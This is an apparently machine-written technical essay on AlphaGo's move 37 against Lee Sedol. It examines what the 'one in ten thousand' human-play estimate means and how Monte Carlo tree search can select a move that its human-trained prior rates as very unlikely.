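# AlphaGo's move 37 and how self-play policies depart from human play

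## Go, policy networks and the programs in this account

The AI company Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Experts had expected play at that level to take at least another ten years (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 had a probability of about one in ten thousand according to its own model of human play. Later programs learned Go and chess purely from games against themselves and dropped parts of the opening theory that people had built up over centuries. Researchers then beat the strongest Go programs with a style of play that loses to amateurs.

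A program that starts from human games can come to play moves that humans would almost never choose, and much of the technical explanation is public. It is less settled whether that explanation carries over to other systems, most obviously language models, which companies first train on human text and then optimise for results. Understanding both issues requires some knowledge of Go and a few terms from machine learning.

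### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, and captured stones are removed from the board. According to the British Go Association's *How to Play*, the liberties of a stone or connected string of stones are the empty points directly beside it, and a player captures an enemy string by filling its last liberty. Players aim to surround empty points, which are called territory. A group that encloses two separate spaces, or eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and players usually remove it at the end of the game without playing out the capture. The game ends after two consecutive passes. White receives a bonus for moving second, often 7.5 points.

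Players count the board's lines from the edge, so the edge is the first line. Ten stones in a row along the second line enclose ten points between themselves and the edge. The same row encloses twenty points on the third line and thirty on the fourth, a comparison that the Go server Pandanet teaches beginners in *How to surround territory*. But an opponent can play underneath a high stone, and a stone on the fifth line is easy to undermine from the third. Opening moves along the sides therefore tend to go on the third line, for territory, or on the fourth, for influence, which is the effect of stones on the open areas around them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying among players that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory and the second only defeat. Pandanet also recommends the third and fourth lines for the opening, but it accepts a corner move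 on the fifth.

Games usually begin in the corners, where two edges of the board already enclose part of the territory. A joseki is a standard corner sequence, worked out by professionals, that experts regard as fair to both sides. Often one player gets the corner and the other gets a wall facing the centre. In the 3-3 invasion, for example, a player enters an opponent's corner at the point where the two third lines cross and forms a group there that can't be captured, while the opponent builds influence outside. Joseki depend on professional consensus, and sequences went in and out of fashion long before computers played well.

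### Policies, values and ways to compare them

A policy is a rule that gives each legal move in a position a probability of being played. In a position with three legal moves, A, B and C, a policy might give 70% to A, 29.99% to B and 0.01% to C. In AlphaGo, a neural network called a policy network computes these probabilities from the stones on the board.

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict human moves. If the human chose move A in a position, training adjusts the network's weights to make A slightly more probable there, and repeats this for millions of other positions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to the results of games. If the program plays move C and wins, C becomes slightly more probable, and if it loses, C becomes less probable. These games can come from self-play, in which a program plays against itself or its earlier versions. For instance, one network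 might play both Black and White and learn from the winner's and the loser's moves.

A prior is the set of probabilities that a policy network gives to moves before any search. A human-trained prior is one that comes from imitation learning. The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by running many simulations from the current position. A move's visits are the number of simulations the search runs through it. If the prior gives a move 70%, that move gets most of the early visits, even if later visits go elsewhere.

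A value network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo's gave a number between −1 for a sure loss and +1 for a sure win, so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the program resigned once its overall evaluation fell below −0.8, a 10% chance.

Elo ratings put playing strength on a scale on which only differences count. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

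1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A player with a lead of 230 rating points, roughly the advantage of one amateur rank, is expected to win 79% of games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, a version that used no human games, at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. That gap predicts about 87 wins in 100. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match, though with far more thinking time than in the games behind the ratings. Such ratings are limited for Go programs because a single number per player cannot represent a circle in which one player beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

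KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a new policy P and an old policy Q in a single position it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

summed over the legal moves a. It is zero when the two policies agree on every move. Let Q be the policy above, with C at 0.01%, and suppose that training produces a P that plays C half the time and keeps A and B in their old proportion. Then D(P‖Q) is about 3.9. With the roles swapped, D(Q‖P) is only about 0.69, because under Q the move C hardly ever comes up. A KL figure therefore means little without its direction. Averages can mislead too. A policy that always played C would have a divergence of ln 10,000, about 9.2, in this position, but if it matched the old policy in the other 199 positions of a game, the average over the game would be below 0.05.

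### How DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to imitate human players. The network learned to predict the move played in each of almost 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The games were amateur ones, and in more than a third of them one side started with extra stones as a handicap. AlphaGo's prior therefore modelled how strong amateurs play online, which differs slightly from how professionals play in title matches.

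On a million positions that DeepMind had kept out of training, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. The best result from any other group was 44.4%. DeepMind got the 57.0% with a wide version of the network, averaging its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The version that played matches was narrower, took about 5 milliseconds and scored 55.4%. In search, speed mattered more than the extra accuracy. AlphaGo won only 5% of games against the match version when it searched with the slower network. This kind of accuracy measures only how often the top-rated move was the human one, not whether people play a move that the network puts at 0.01% once in ten thousand such positions.

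DeepMind then copied the network and improved the copy by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a variety that kept it from fitting itself to one opponent. For each of its moves the training step then changed the weights ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ,

where p(a|s) is the probability of move a in position s, and z is +1 if the copy won the game and −1 if it lost. Imitation learning uses the same expression without the z. The difference is that the move a now comes from the program and not from a human, and that a loss pushes the move's probability down. A day of this, about 1.28 million games, was enough for the copy to win more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per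 move and the copy did no search at all. Earlier networks that had learned only by imitation had managed 11%.

DeepMind first trained the value network on positions from the human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. In each of these games, the imitation network played the opening moves, one random move followed, and the improved copy played both sides to the end. The value network therefore learned to predict the winner when the improved copy plays both sides from a given position.

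During play, tree search combined the networks with quick playouts to the end of the game by a much cruder policy, which matched human moves only 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds per move. The prior came from the imitation network. AlphaGo played better with it than with the improved copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, did better when it was derived from the improved copy. AlphaGo therefore took its candidate moves from a model of human play, and much of its judgement of those moves from self-play. The policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the full program on one machine reached 2,890.

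### From AlphaGo Fan to KataGo

DeepMind later named its versions of AlphaGo, two of them after the professionals they had beaten. In the table, "human games" means games played by people and used in training.

| Program | Year | Human games used? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | Yes | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | Yes, to start training | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
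| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | No | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | No | Extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) |
| KataGo | 2020 (paper); training continues | Not in the paper's run; some outside data since | Overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are the most closely matched pair in this list. They share a network design, a learning algorithm and a search algorithm, but Master began by imitating human games and kept some handcrafted inputs and the quick playouts. AlphaGo Zero began from random play and trained on the moves its own search selected. Because the programs differ in more than their use of human data, comparing them does not isolate the effect of that data.

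Researchers outside the large companies can study KataGo most easily, since its code and networks are public. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play with no outside games. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. Wu used a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a form of Go scoring that a computer can apply mechanically. AlphaGo Zero's self-play used the same scoring system because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled.

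Some KataGo networks learned from outside data as well as self-play. KataGo's developers tried a limited amount of such data at the end of a run in June 2020 and still use some. They consider it unnecessary for top-level play but helpful in positions that occur in human games and not in self-play. The networks also keep changing, so a finding about one may not hold for the next. KataGo's public run, which volunteers have supplied with over 106 million training games since November 2020, switched in August 2026 to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

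AlphaGo Lee, the version that played move 37, is the least documented of DeepMind's Go programs and never had a full paper of its own. Silver and colleagues describe it in one paragraph of the Methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper, where they call it similar in most regards to AlphaGo Fan and list the differences. DeepMind trained its value network on fast games played by the whole program, including search, whereas AlphaGo Fan's was trained on games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated that procedure "several times". The policy and value networks were also larger, with 12 convolutional layers of 256 planes, and were trained for more iterations. The program ran on 48 of Google's TPU chips.

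The Methods omit the number of rounds and extra iterations, and which human games were used to train this policy network. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the program of the 2016 paper (AlphaGo Fan) version 13 and the one that played in Seoul (AlphaGo Lee) version 18, so there may have been several versions in between. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144, a gap that predicts about 97 wins in 100 games for AlphaGo Lee. The Methods also omit how often AlphaGo Lee's policy network predicted the human move. The closest published figure is 55.9%, for a network in the 2016 paper that had the same width but was trained for fewer iterations.

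## Move 37 and what "one in ten thousand" measures

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the second game of their match on 10 March 2016, with AlphaGo as Black. With move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits on the fourth line, against third-line stones, were common, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Conventional teaching held that this gives away too much, because it invites the opponent to build territory along the fourth line instead of the third.

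David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, was in Seoul for the match. In a 2020 interview quoted by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, he recalled that shocked players thought the operator might have made a mistake. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written during the match, reports that Michael Redmond, the 9-dan professional who commented in English for DeepMind, took the move for a transmission error and thought a point three rows further down would have been more normal. Lee left his seat at around this time, as the public radio station KVNF (2016) reported from the Korea Herald, and he used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply.

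The move also surprised DeepMind's own staff. Lucas Baker, who later co-wrote *Innovations of AlphaGo*, was explaining the games to colleagues in the company's London office. One of them, Marc Lanctot, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback, paused, and said he wouldn't expect to see the move in a human game. The group then spent an hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. Some professionals may have been less impressed. A poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from that day, had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but wasn't sure it was this one.

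The game lasted 211 moves. Lee resigned when he was a few points behind, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). Motherboard reported that he told the press conference there had not been a moment when he thought AlphaGo's moves were unreasonable, and he did not afterwards describe move 37 as a strange choice.

### Whose estimate it was

In a post on Google's blog just after the match, DeepMind wrote that "based on our data" the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Silver gave the same figure to Cade Metz of Wired. Numbers of this kind come from AlphaGo's policy network trained on human games. The network assigns a probability to every legal move, including moves that nobody in the training games played in a similar position.

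People often retell the one-in-ten-thousand figure as a fact about the historical record. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a paper mainly about how people interpret language, describes it first as the chance that a human professional would play move 37 and later as a rating by the "human game corpus". Both descriptions are wrong. Nobody could have counted how often humans played the move, because by move 37 almost every game of Go has reached a position that no earlier game contained. Observing even ten examples of a one-in-ten-thousand move would take about 100,000 games that all passed through exactly this position. The 160,000 games in DeepMind's training set each had a different position at move 37, so the network generalised from positions that resembled this one in ways that mattered to its predictions.

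The human players were also strong amateurs from the KGS games, not professionals as a group, though the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* put the lower limit at 5 dan rather than 6. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which compares game programs with the statistical models economists fit to people's decisions, also describes the network as a model of professional play. The distinction could matter, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A top professional reads the board better than an amateur and might see the point of an odd move, but has also had years of training in the convention that AlphaGo broke.

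The estimate is also specific to its period, because it reflects how one network modelled strong online players from before 2016. Silver said in the same interview that the idea is "part of Go knowledge now". If so, a network trained in the same way on games from the 2020s would probably give the move a higher probability.

A further uncertainty is how DeepMind read the number off. Game programs often rescale a policy's probabilities before the search uses them, by means of a setting called the temperature. With temperature T, a move with probability p(a) gets the new probability

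q(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Moves near the bottom are very sensitive to this. Take the three-move policy from the previous section, with A at 70%, B at 29.99% and C at 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.5, C rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 575. At two thirds, it falls to about 1 in 750,000. Google's post did not specify whether its figure came before or after any rescaling, so the network's unadjusted estimate for move 37 could have been quite different from the famous one.

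DeepMind does not seem to have published the log for that position, which would settle this. In September 2016 the company released long match commentaries by Fan Hui, the European champion, with the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, noted that the commentaries included AlphaGo's real-time assessments of the games, which would show its estimates of who was winning. He mentioned no table of move probabilities. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is also suspiciously round, so it is probably only approximate.

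### How unusual a move at that level is

After 36 moves, 325 of the board's 361 points were empty, so a player who picked one at random would choose AlphaGo's point with a probability of 1 in 325. The network's figure was about 30 times lower. Nearly every move on a Go board is one that no competent player would consider, so a good model of human play puts almost all of its probability on a handful of points, and the rest have to fall below 1 in 325. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the network rated the move much worse than a random one.

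*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* reports that the policy network's five most probable moves included the human choice almost 90% of the time. If the network's probabilities were about right on average, all other moves shared a little over 10%. In a position with 325 empty points, that averages about 1 in 3,200 for each of the other 320. Move 37, at one in ten thousand, was therefore about a third as probable as the average move outside the top five. Most of those moves would fall far below that average, because the sixth and seventh choices would take much of the 10%. The network quite possibly ranked move 37 above most legal moves. Its rank would be more informative than its probability, but DeepMind has not published the rank.

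Rare moves are more common as a group than individually. Suppose that nearly all of the 325 moves had a probability of 1 in 10,000. Humans in such positions would then play one of them about 3% of the time. The real share must be smaller, because many moves would have a much lower probability, but it is not negligible. Lee made 516 moves in the five games. If moves rated at 1 in 10,000 or lower made up 1% of the probability in a typical position, a player whom the network modelled correctly would make about five of them over that many moves. If they made up only 0.1%, the expected number would be about half a move, and the chance of seeing at least one would still be around 40%. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game as for AlphaGo's move 37.

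This reasoning assumes that the network was well calibrated, meaning that humans played about one in ten thousand of the moves it rated at 1 in 10,000. Its training gives some reason to expect this. DeepMind trained the network by maximum likelihood, which amounts to giving it a penalty of −ln p whenever a human played a move to which it had assigned probability p. The penalty is 0.6 for a move rated at 55% and 9.2 for one rated at 0.01%. If the network habitually rated such unlikely moves too low, it would receive a large penalty each time a human played one, and training would push the ratings up.

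But this pressure works on averages over millions of positions. A network can be right about rare moves in general and badly wrong about fifth-line shoulder hits, particularly if people seldom played them because of teaching and habit, and the training data didn't include what a strong player would do in the few positions where they work. DeepMind had enough data to check whether the network was right about rare moves in general. Its million held-out positions contained something like 250 million legal moves. If the network gave just one in a hundred of those a probability close to 1 in 10,000, and it was calibrated, humans would have played about 250 of them. The researchers could have compared this with the actual count, but they published only the accuracy of the network's first choice.

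### The problem of picking the move afterwards

AlphaGo made 517 moves in the match, and nobody chose move 37 of game 2 for study in advance. People noticed it because it looked strange, and DeepMind then looked up its probability. One would expect a low probability for a move singled out from so many for its strangeness.

AlphaGo made other unusual moves in the same game. The news report *AI beats human Go grandmaster... again* (2016) described several of its early moves as shockingly unconventional. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, picked out two. At move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where professionals would first have extended, to play at the top. At move 15, it played a peep, a move that threatens to cut between two enemy stones and that players usually save for much later. Kierulf, who writes Go software, thought that move 37 made these earlier oddities work. If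 he was right, AlphaGo departed from human play over a sequence of moves, and the network's figure for move 37 captures only part of that departure.

The low probability is still accurate, but the selection of move 37 weakens what it can show about AlphaGo's style. A fairer test would fix the measure first and apply it to every move, for example by comparing the average of −ln p over all 517 of AlphaGo's moves with the average over Lee's 516. Move 37 would add 9.2 to AlphaGo's total, or only about 0.018 per move over the whole match. If AlphaGo's average were clearly higher than Lee's, the program would have departed from the human model in general. If not, it would have played mostly human-looking moves with a few exceptions. DeepMind has the numbers for this comparison, but nobody outside the company can do the calculation with the original network.

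*Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) used a cruder measure of this type, the distance between each stone and the next one placed, to compare whole games by ordinary players, professionals and AlphaGo. It generated the distribution of distances 10,000 times for each group to see how much the results might vary by chance. Professionals differed from ordinary players, and AlphaGo differed from professionals by more than chance would plausibly produce. The hindsight problem doesn't arise in the same form because nobody picked out individual moves.

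The conclusion in the paper's title is much less convincing. It rests on the idea that long jumps across the board reflect an ability to see the whole board, and that AlphaGo has more of this ability than professionals do. But a beginner who placed stones at random would jump around the board more than either. The distances are evidence that AlphaGo's games differed from professional games, but not that the difference made its play better. Judging that requires looking at the quality of the moves.

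### How good the move was

At the time, Redmond called the game beautiful and innovative and praised the opening in particular, in remarks collected in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory in the area, by Kierulf's count. Silver gave the strongest praise in a later interview, saying that the move "turned out to be a brilliant move" and made a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game.

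The people who made these judgements knew who had won, and they were either weaker than the program or had helped to build it. KataGo's evaluations are more reliable because it is much stronger than any human. Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a match in which KataGo gave Shin Jinseo, the top human player, a two-stone handicap, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, called it the first match between the top human and an AI that everyone knew to be superhuman. People could still doubt that AlphaGo was superhuman when it played.

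David Wu, KataGo's main developer, later looked at move 37 with a recent network. Before any search, the network gave the move a prior probability of about 25%. Wu concluded that the move is an intuitive option for a modern program, which doesn't need a deep search to find it. There are no critical tactics around the move, and the possible continuations are fairly obvious. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Wu also found that the evaluation hardly changed over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about as good.

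The gap between the two priors is enormous: 25% is 2,500 times as much as 0.01%. It also puts a lower limit on the KL divergence between them in this position. Let P be the recent KataGo network's prior and Q AlphaGo's human-trained one, and treat all the moves other than move 37 as a single alternative. Lumping moves together can only reduce the divergence, so

D(P‖Q) ≥ 0.25 ln(0.25/0.0001) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.9999) ≈ 1.74.

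That is large, at a little under half the 3.9 in the previous section's example. But people chose this position because a program played an odd move in it, so 1.74 can't be taken as typical of how far KataGo has moved from human play. The two networks also differ in size, design and training, and DeepMind's figure may include a temperature adjustment.

KataGo's recent networks have trained on some outside data, which could include positions from this match, so they may have learned the move from the game itself. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (December 2019) ran the game through KataGo some months before the developers' June 2020 trial of outside data. KataGo chose the same shoulder hit, but would have first made another exchange, a move that the opponent has to answer. A program that had learned from self-play therefore arrived at the same idea independently of AlphaGo.

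KataGo's first choice at move 37, though, was a different move. The shoulder hit was a good idea played one exchange early, at least by the standards of 2019, and according to Wu's later comment it was one of several moves of about the same value. Neither analysis supports calling it the best move on the board, but it wasn't a mistake that happened to work either. The professionals who at first thought the stone was in the wrong place were wrong about its value. The move remains impressive because a model of strong human play gave almost no probability to it, while much stronger programs rate it as sound.

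Silver's account of the move as decisive looks too strong. A move gains only as much as it improves on the best alternative, so if other moves were about as good, AlphaGo could have played one of them and kept roughly the same chances. Reports from the day don't describe move 37 as the turning point either. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal. If he meant halfway by number of moves, that was almost 70 moves after move 37. The British Go Association thought that Lee had been outclassed in some of the middle-game fighting in the centre. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan whom Hassabis quoted, blamed mistakes that Lee made later still, when he was in overtime and had 60 seconds for each move.

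Move 37 could have mattered more than an engine's evaluation suggests because it used up Lee's time. He spent about a sixth of his remaining time on his reply, and if Yoo was right, he lost because of errors under time pressure. KataGo's evaluation doesn't account for surprise or time pressure. But Lee might well have run short of time anyway in a game that lasted nearly five hours, and AlphaGo also used up its own two hours. A random move in an odd place might also have made him think for a long time, so an effect on his clock would be evidence that the move was surprising, not that it was good.

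The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul had a prior trained on human games, and that prior was strongly biased against move 37. Fan Hui's description of AlphaGo in the September commentaries as "unconstrained by human biases" is therefore not quite accurate for that version. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) inferred that some other part of the program must have rated the move highly enough to outweigh the prior. Bailey attributed the high rating to the value network, and so to self-play, because the quick playouts used a policy that had also learned from human positions. If AlphaGo were trained again from the start by the same method, it might never explore such moves in its self-play games, and then it would not learn that they could be good.

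## How tree search can choose a move its prior rates as very unlikely

AlphaGo played move 37 even though its prior gave the move almost no probability. The prior affects how soon the search tries a move and how often it does so early on, but simulation results outweigh the prior as they accumulate. A low prior therefore delays the exploration of a move, but the move can still be chosen. DeepMind published the search formula and its settings for the version that beat Fan Hui, so anyone can estimate the delay by hand.

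### One simulation

The search builds a tree with the current position at its root. Each legal move from a position is a branch leading to the next position. For each branch, AlphaGo stores the move's prior P, the number of visits so far, and Q, the average result of the simulations that went through the move. Q uses the same scale as the value network, from −1 to +1. Silver and colleagues divide each simulation into four steps.

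The first step is selection. The simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, and in each position it takes the move with the largest Q + u, where

u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

The total is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The bonus u is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks when the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, because the total keeps rising. When the opponent is to move, the same rule applies with values taken from the opponent's side.

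The second step is expansion. When a move at the edge of the tree has had more than about 40 visits, AlphaGo adds the position after it to the tree, and the policy network computes a prior for each legal move there. A cruder policy supplies placeholder probabilities until the network's priors are ready.

The value network then estimates who will win from the position the simulation has reached, and a quick playout to the end of the game gives a second result, +1 or −1. AlphaGo weights the two equally.

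In the last step, backup, the program adds these results to the averages of all the moves along the path. The next simulation starts at the root and uses the updated averages. AlphaGo runs 40 search threads in parallel, and during each simulation it counts three imaginary losses against that simulation's path to steer the other threads toward different paths.

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the root move with the most visits. A few lucky results can give a rarely visited move a high Q, but a move gets many visits only if its results stay good as the search continues. If the most visited move doesn't have the highest Q, the program searches for longer. After it plays, it keeps the part of the tree below its move and keeps searching it while the opponent thinks.

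### How long a low prior delays a move

In the match against Fan Hui, c was 5. For an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001, the bonus after N simulations is 5 × 0.0001 × √N, or 0.0005 × √N. Suppose the move's value starts 0.1 below the favourite's, a difference of five percentage points in winning probability. The bonus makes up this difference when √N reaches 200, so the search first tries the move after about 40,000 simulations. If the move starts 0.05 behind, this happens after about 10,000.

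These figures leave out the favourite's own bonus. If the favourite has a prior of 50% and has received nearly all the visits, the search first tries the unlikely move after about 49,500 simulations in the first case and 18,700 in the second.

That does not take AlphaGo long. Each processor thread ran about 1,000 playouts per second, at least from an empty board, and the single-machine version had 48 processors. With one thread per processor, it could run up to 48,000 simulations per second. The multi-machine version had 1,202 processors.

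The size of the gap is an assumption, because an unvisited move has no results to average. Silver and colleagues set its visit count and total value to zero, which leaves Q undefined until the first visit. If the program used zero, the value of an even game, the gap depended on who was winning. With a 55% chance of winning, the favourite's Q is 0.1, as in the example. At 70% it is 0.4, and the simple calculation gives 640,000 simulations. The program would then be slow to consider unlikely moves when it was ahead, but would try every move early when it was behind, because an unvisited move would look better than those it had examined.

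### Whether the temperature flattened the prior

The delay also depends on how AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's probabilities. The published settings include a "softmax temperature" β of 0.67. The formula for the prior uses β as an exponent, so a move with probability p gets a prior proportional to p^0.67, which flattens the distribution. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, move C's probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.0021 when raised to this power, and its prior is about 1 in 590 once the three priors are scaled to add up to one.

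But if 0.67 were an ordinary temperature, the exponent would be one divided by 0.67, which would do the opposite and put C at about 1 in 700,000. *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a post about an open-source version of AlphaZero, uses that convention for the final choice of move.

The paper's name for β therefore conflicts with its formula. Flattening is the more likely reading, because the formula is more explicit and because flattening better suits a search that is supposed to consider several moves. A move like C that started 0.1 behind would be selected after about 700 simulations with the flattened prior, but only after about 200 million with the sharpened one, which would take the single-machine version more than an hour.

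The one in ten thousand figure for move 37 could be the policy network's own output or the prior after flattening. If it was the network's own output, and the program in Seoul used the same settings as in the Fan Hui match, the search would have reached the move almost at once. If it was the flattened prior, the network's own probability was much lower, probably one in several hundred thousand. In both cases, AlphaGo had enough simulations for the search to reach the move.

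### From the first visit to the move on the board

AlphaGo plays the move its search has visited most, and a move with a tiny prior gets that many visits only if its Q is high. Suppose the search finds that such a move's Q is 0.1 higher than the favourite's. Nearly every simulation then goes through the rare move, even though its own bonus is negligible, because the favourite's bonus is too small to close the gap. If the favourite already had 49,500 visits when the search first tried the rare move, the rare move needs about as many to overtake it, which brings the total to roughly 100,000 simulations. A rare move with a lower Q than the favourite's gets only occasional further visits.

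Luck also affects how soon the search returns to a rare move, because after one visit half of the move's Q is the value network's estimate and half is the result of a single playout. If the value network gives the move 0.1 but the playout ends in a loss, Q is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.45. If the favourite's Q is zero, the second visit then comes only after about 3.2 million simulations with a prior of 0.0001, or about 11,000 with the flattened prior of 1 in 590. Had the playout ended in a win, Q would have been 0.55, and the search would have returned to the move at once. One unlucky playout could therefore greatly delay the search's return to a good move with a low prior. Later programs that dropped playouts avoid this source of noise.

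The value network learned from self-play, but the playout policy learned from 8 million positions in human games on Tygem, another Go server. Half of Q therefore came from games that this policy, a crude imitation of human players, played to the end. Even this half measured who won, not whether a human would have chosen the move. Q therefore did not penalize a move for being rare, and rarity affected the search only through P.

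Bailey's inference that the value network was responsible for move 37 is plausible for this reason, and also because the move's benefits, by Wu's account, lay far ahead in the game. The crude playout policy seems unlikely to have made consistent use of them. For one position in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues show separate averages from the value network and the playouts, along with the priors and each move's share of the simulations. The same breakdown for move 37 would settle whether the value network was responsible.

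The prior still helped the search overall. Without the value network, the single-machine program's Elo rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416, and without the playouts it fell to 2,177. When DeepMind replaced the policy network's priors with those of the cruder policy, the rating fell to 2,077, the largest drop of the three. Most moves that the network rated as very unlikely were bad, and the search gained more from skipping them than it lost by occasionally being slow to find a good one.

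### Search as optimisation with a penalty

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, put the trade-off between prior and value into a single formula. They studied the selection rule that AlphaGo shares with its successors and asked how the visits end up divided among the moves. The visit shares, they showed, approximate the distribution y that maximises

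Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ D(P‖y),

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The first term is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by KL divergence. Its weight is

λ = c√N / (N + number of legal moves).

When the number of simulations N is much larger than the number of legal moves, the penalty weight λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations make the penalty about ten times weaker.

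Reinforcement learning methods often use a KL penalty too, but usually with the two distributions swapped, as D(y‖P). The order matters a lot for rare moves. With D(P‖y), the best distribution is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is chosen so that the shares add up to one. With D(y‖P), y(a) is proportional to P(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). The table assumes 325 legal moves and c = 5, and gives the best share for a move with a prior of 0.0001 and a Q value 0.1 higher than that of every other move.

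| Simulations | λ | Share with D(P‖y), as in tree search | Share with D(y‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 52% | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 84% | 5.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 95% | over 99.9% |

In the tree-search column, the share jumps once λ falls below the move's advantage of 0.1. It is then close to 1 − λ/0.1 and hardly depends on the rare move's prior. D(P‖y) is large mainly when y gives almost no probability to moves the prior favours, so shifting a lot of probability onto one rare move adds only a small penalty as long as the others keep a little. D(y‖P) directly penalises any probability placed on moves the prior rates as unlikely, which is why the rare move still has so little after 10,000 simulations.

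The table's figures hold only if the search already has the right values. The move in this example may have no visits after 10,000 simulations, so its Q would still be unknown. Grill and colleagues list this as a weakness of the standard rule, because some moves need a large simulation budget before the search tries them even once. They also note that when the search does find a promising move, the visit counts take many more simulations to catch up. In the earlier example, the rare move had half of the visits after about 100,000 simulations, while the formula would have given it 84%.

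To fix this, they computed the best distribution directly from the Q values and used it in place of the visit counts. The modified program did better than the original on Atari video games and control tasks, particularly with few simulations. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* addresses the same problem. Even if the search correctly evaluates the moves it considers, the visit counts after a few simulations may not be a better policy than the prior. This matters less at the root for a program that runs as many simulations as AlphaGo, but it matters further down the tree.

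### Why a weaker player was the better guide

The root can get enough visits for the search to correct a poor prior, but a position six moves ahead often can't, because positions deep in the tree get only a small part of the simulations. In a position with N visits, and again ignoring the favourite's bonus, the search tries an unvisited move that starts 0.1 behind only if its prior is above 0.1/(5√N). This threshold is 1 in 5,000 with 10,000 visits and 1 in 500 with 100 visits.

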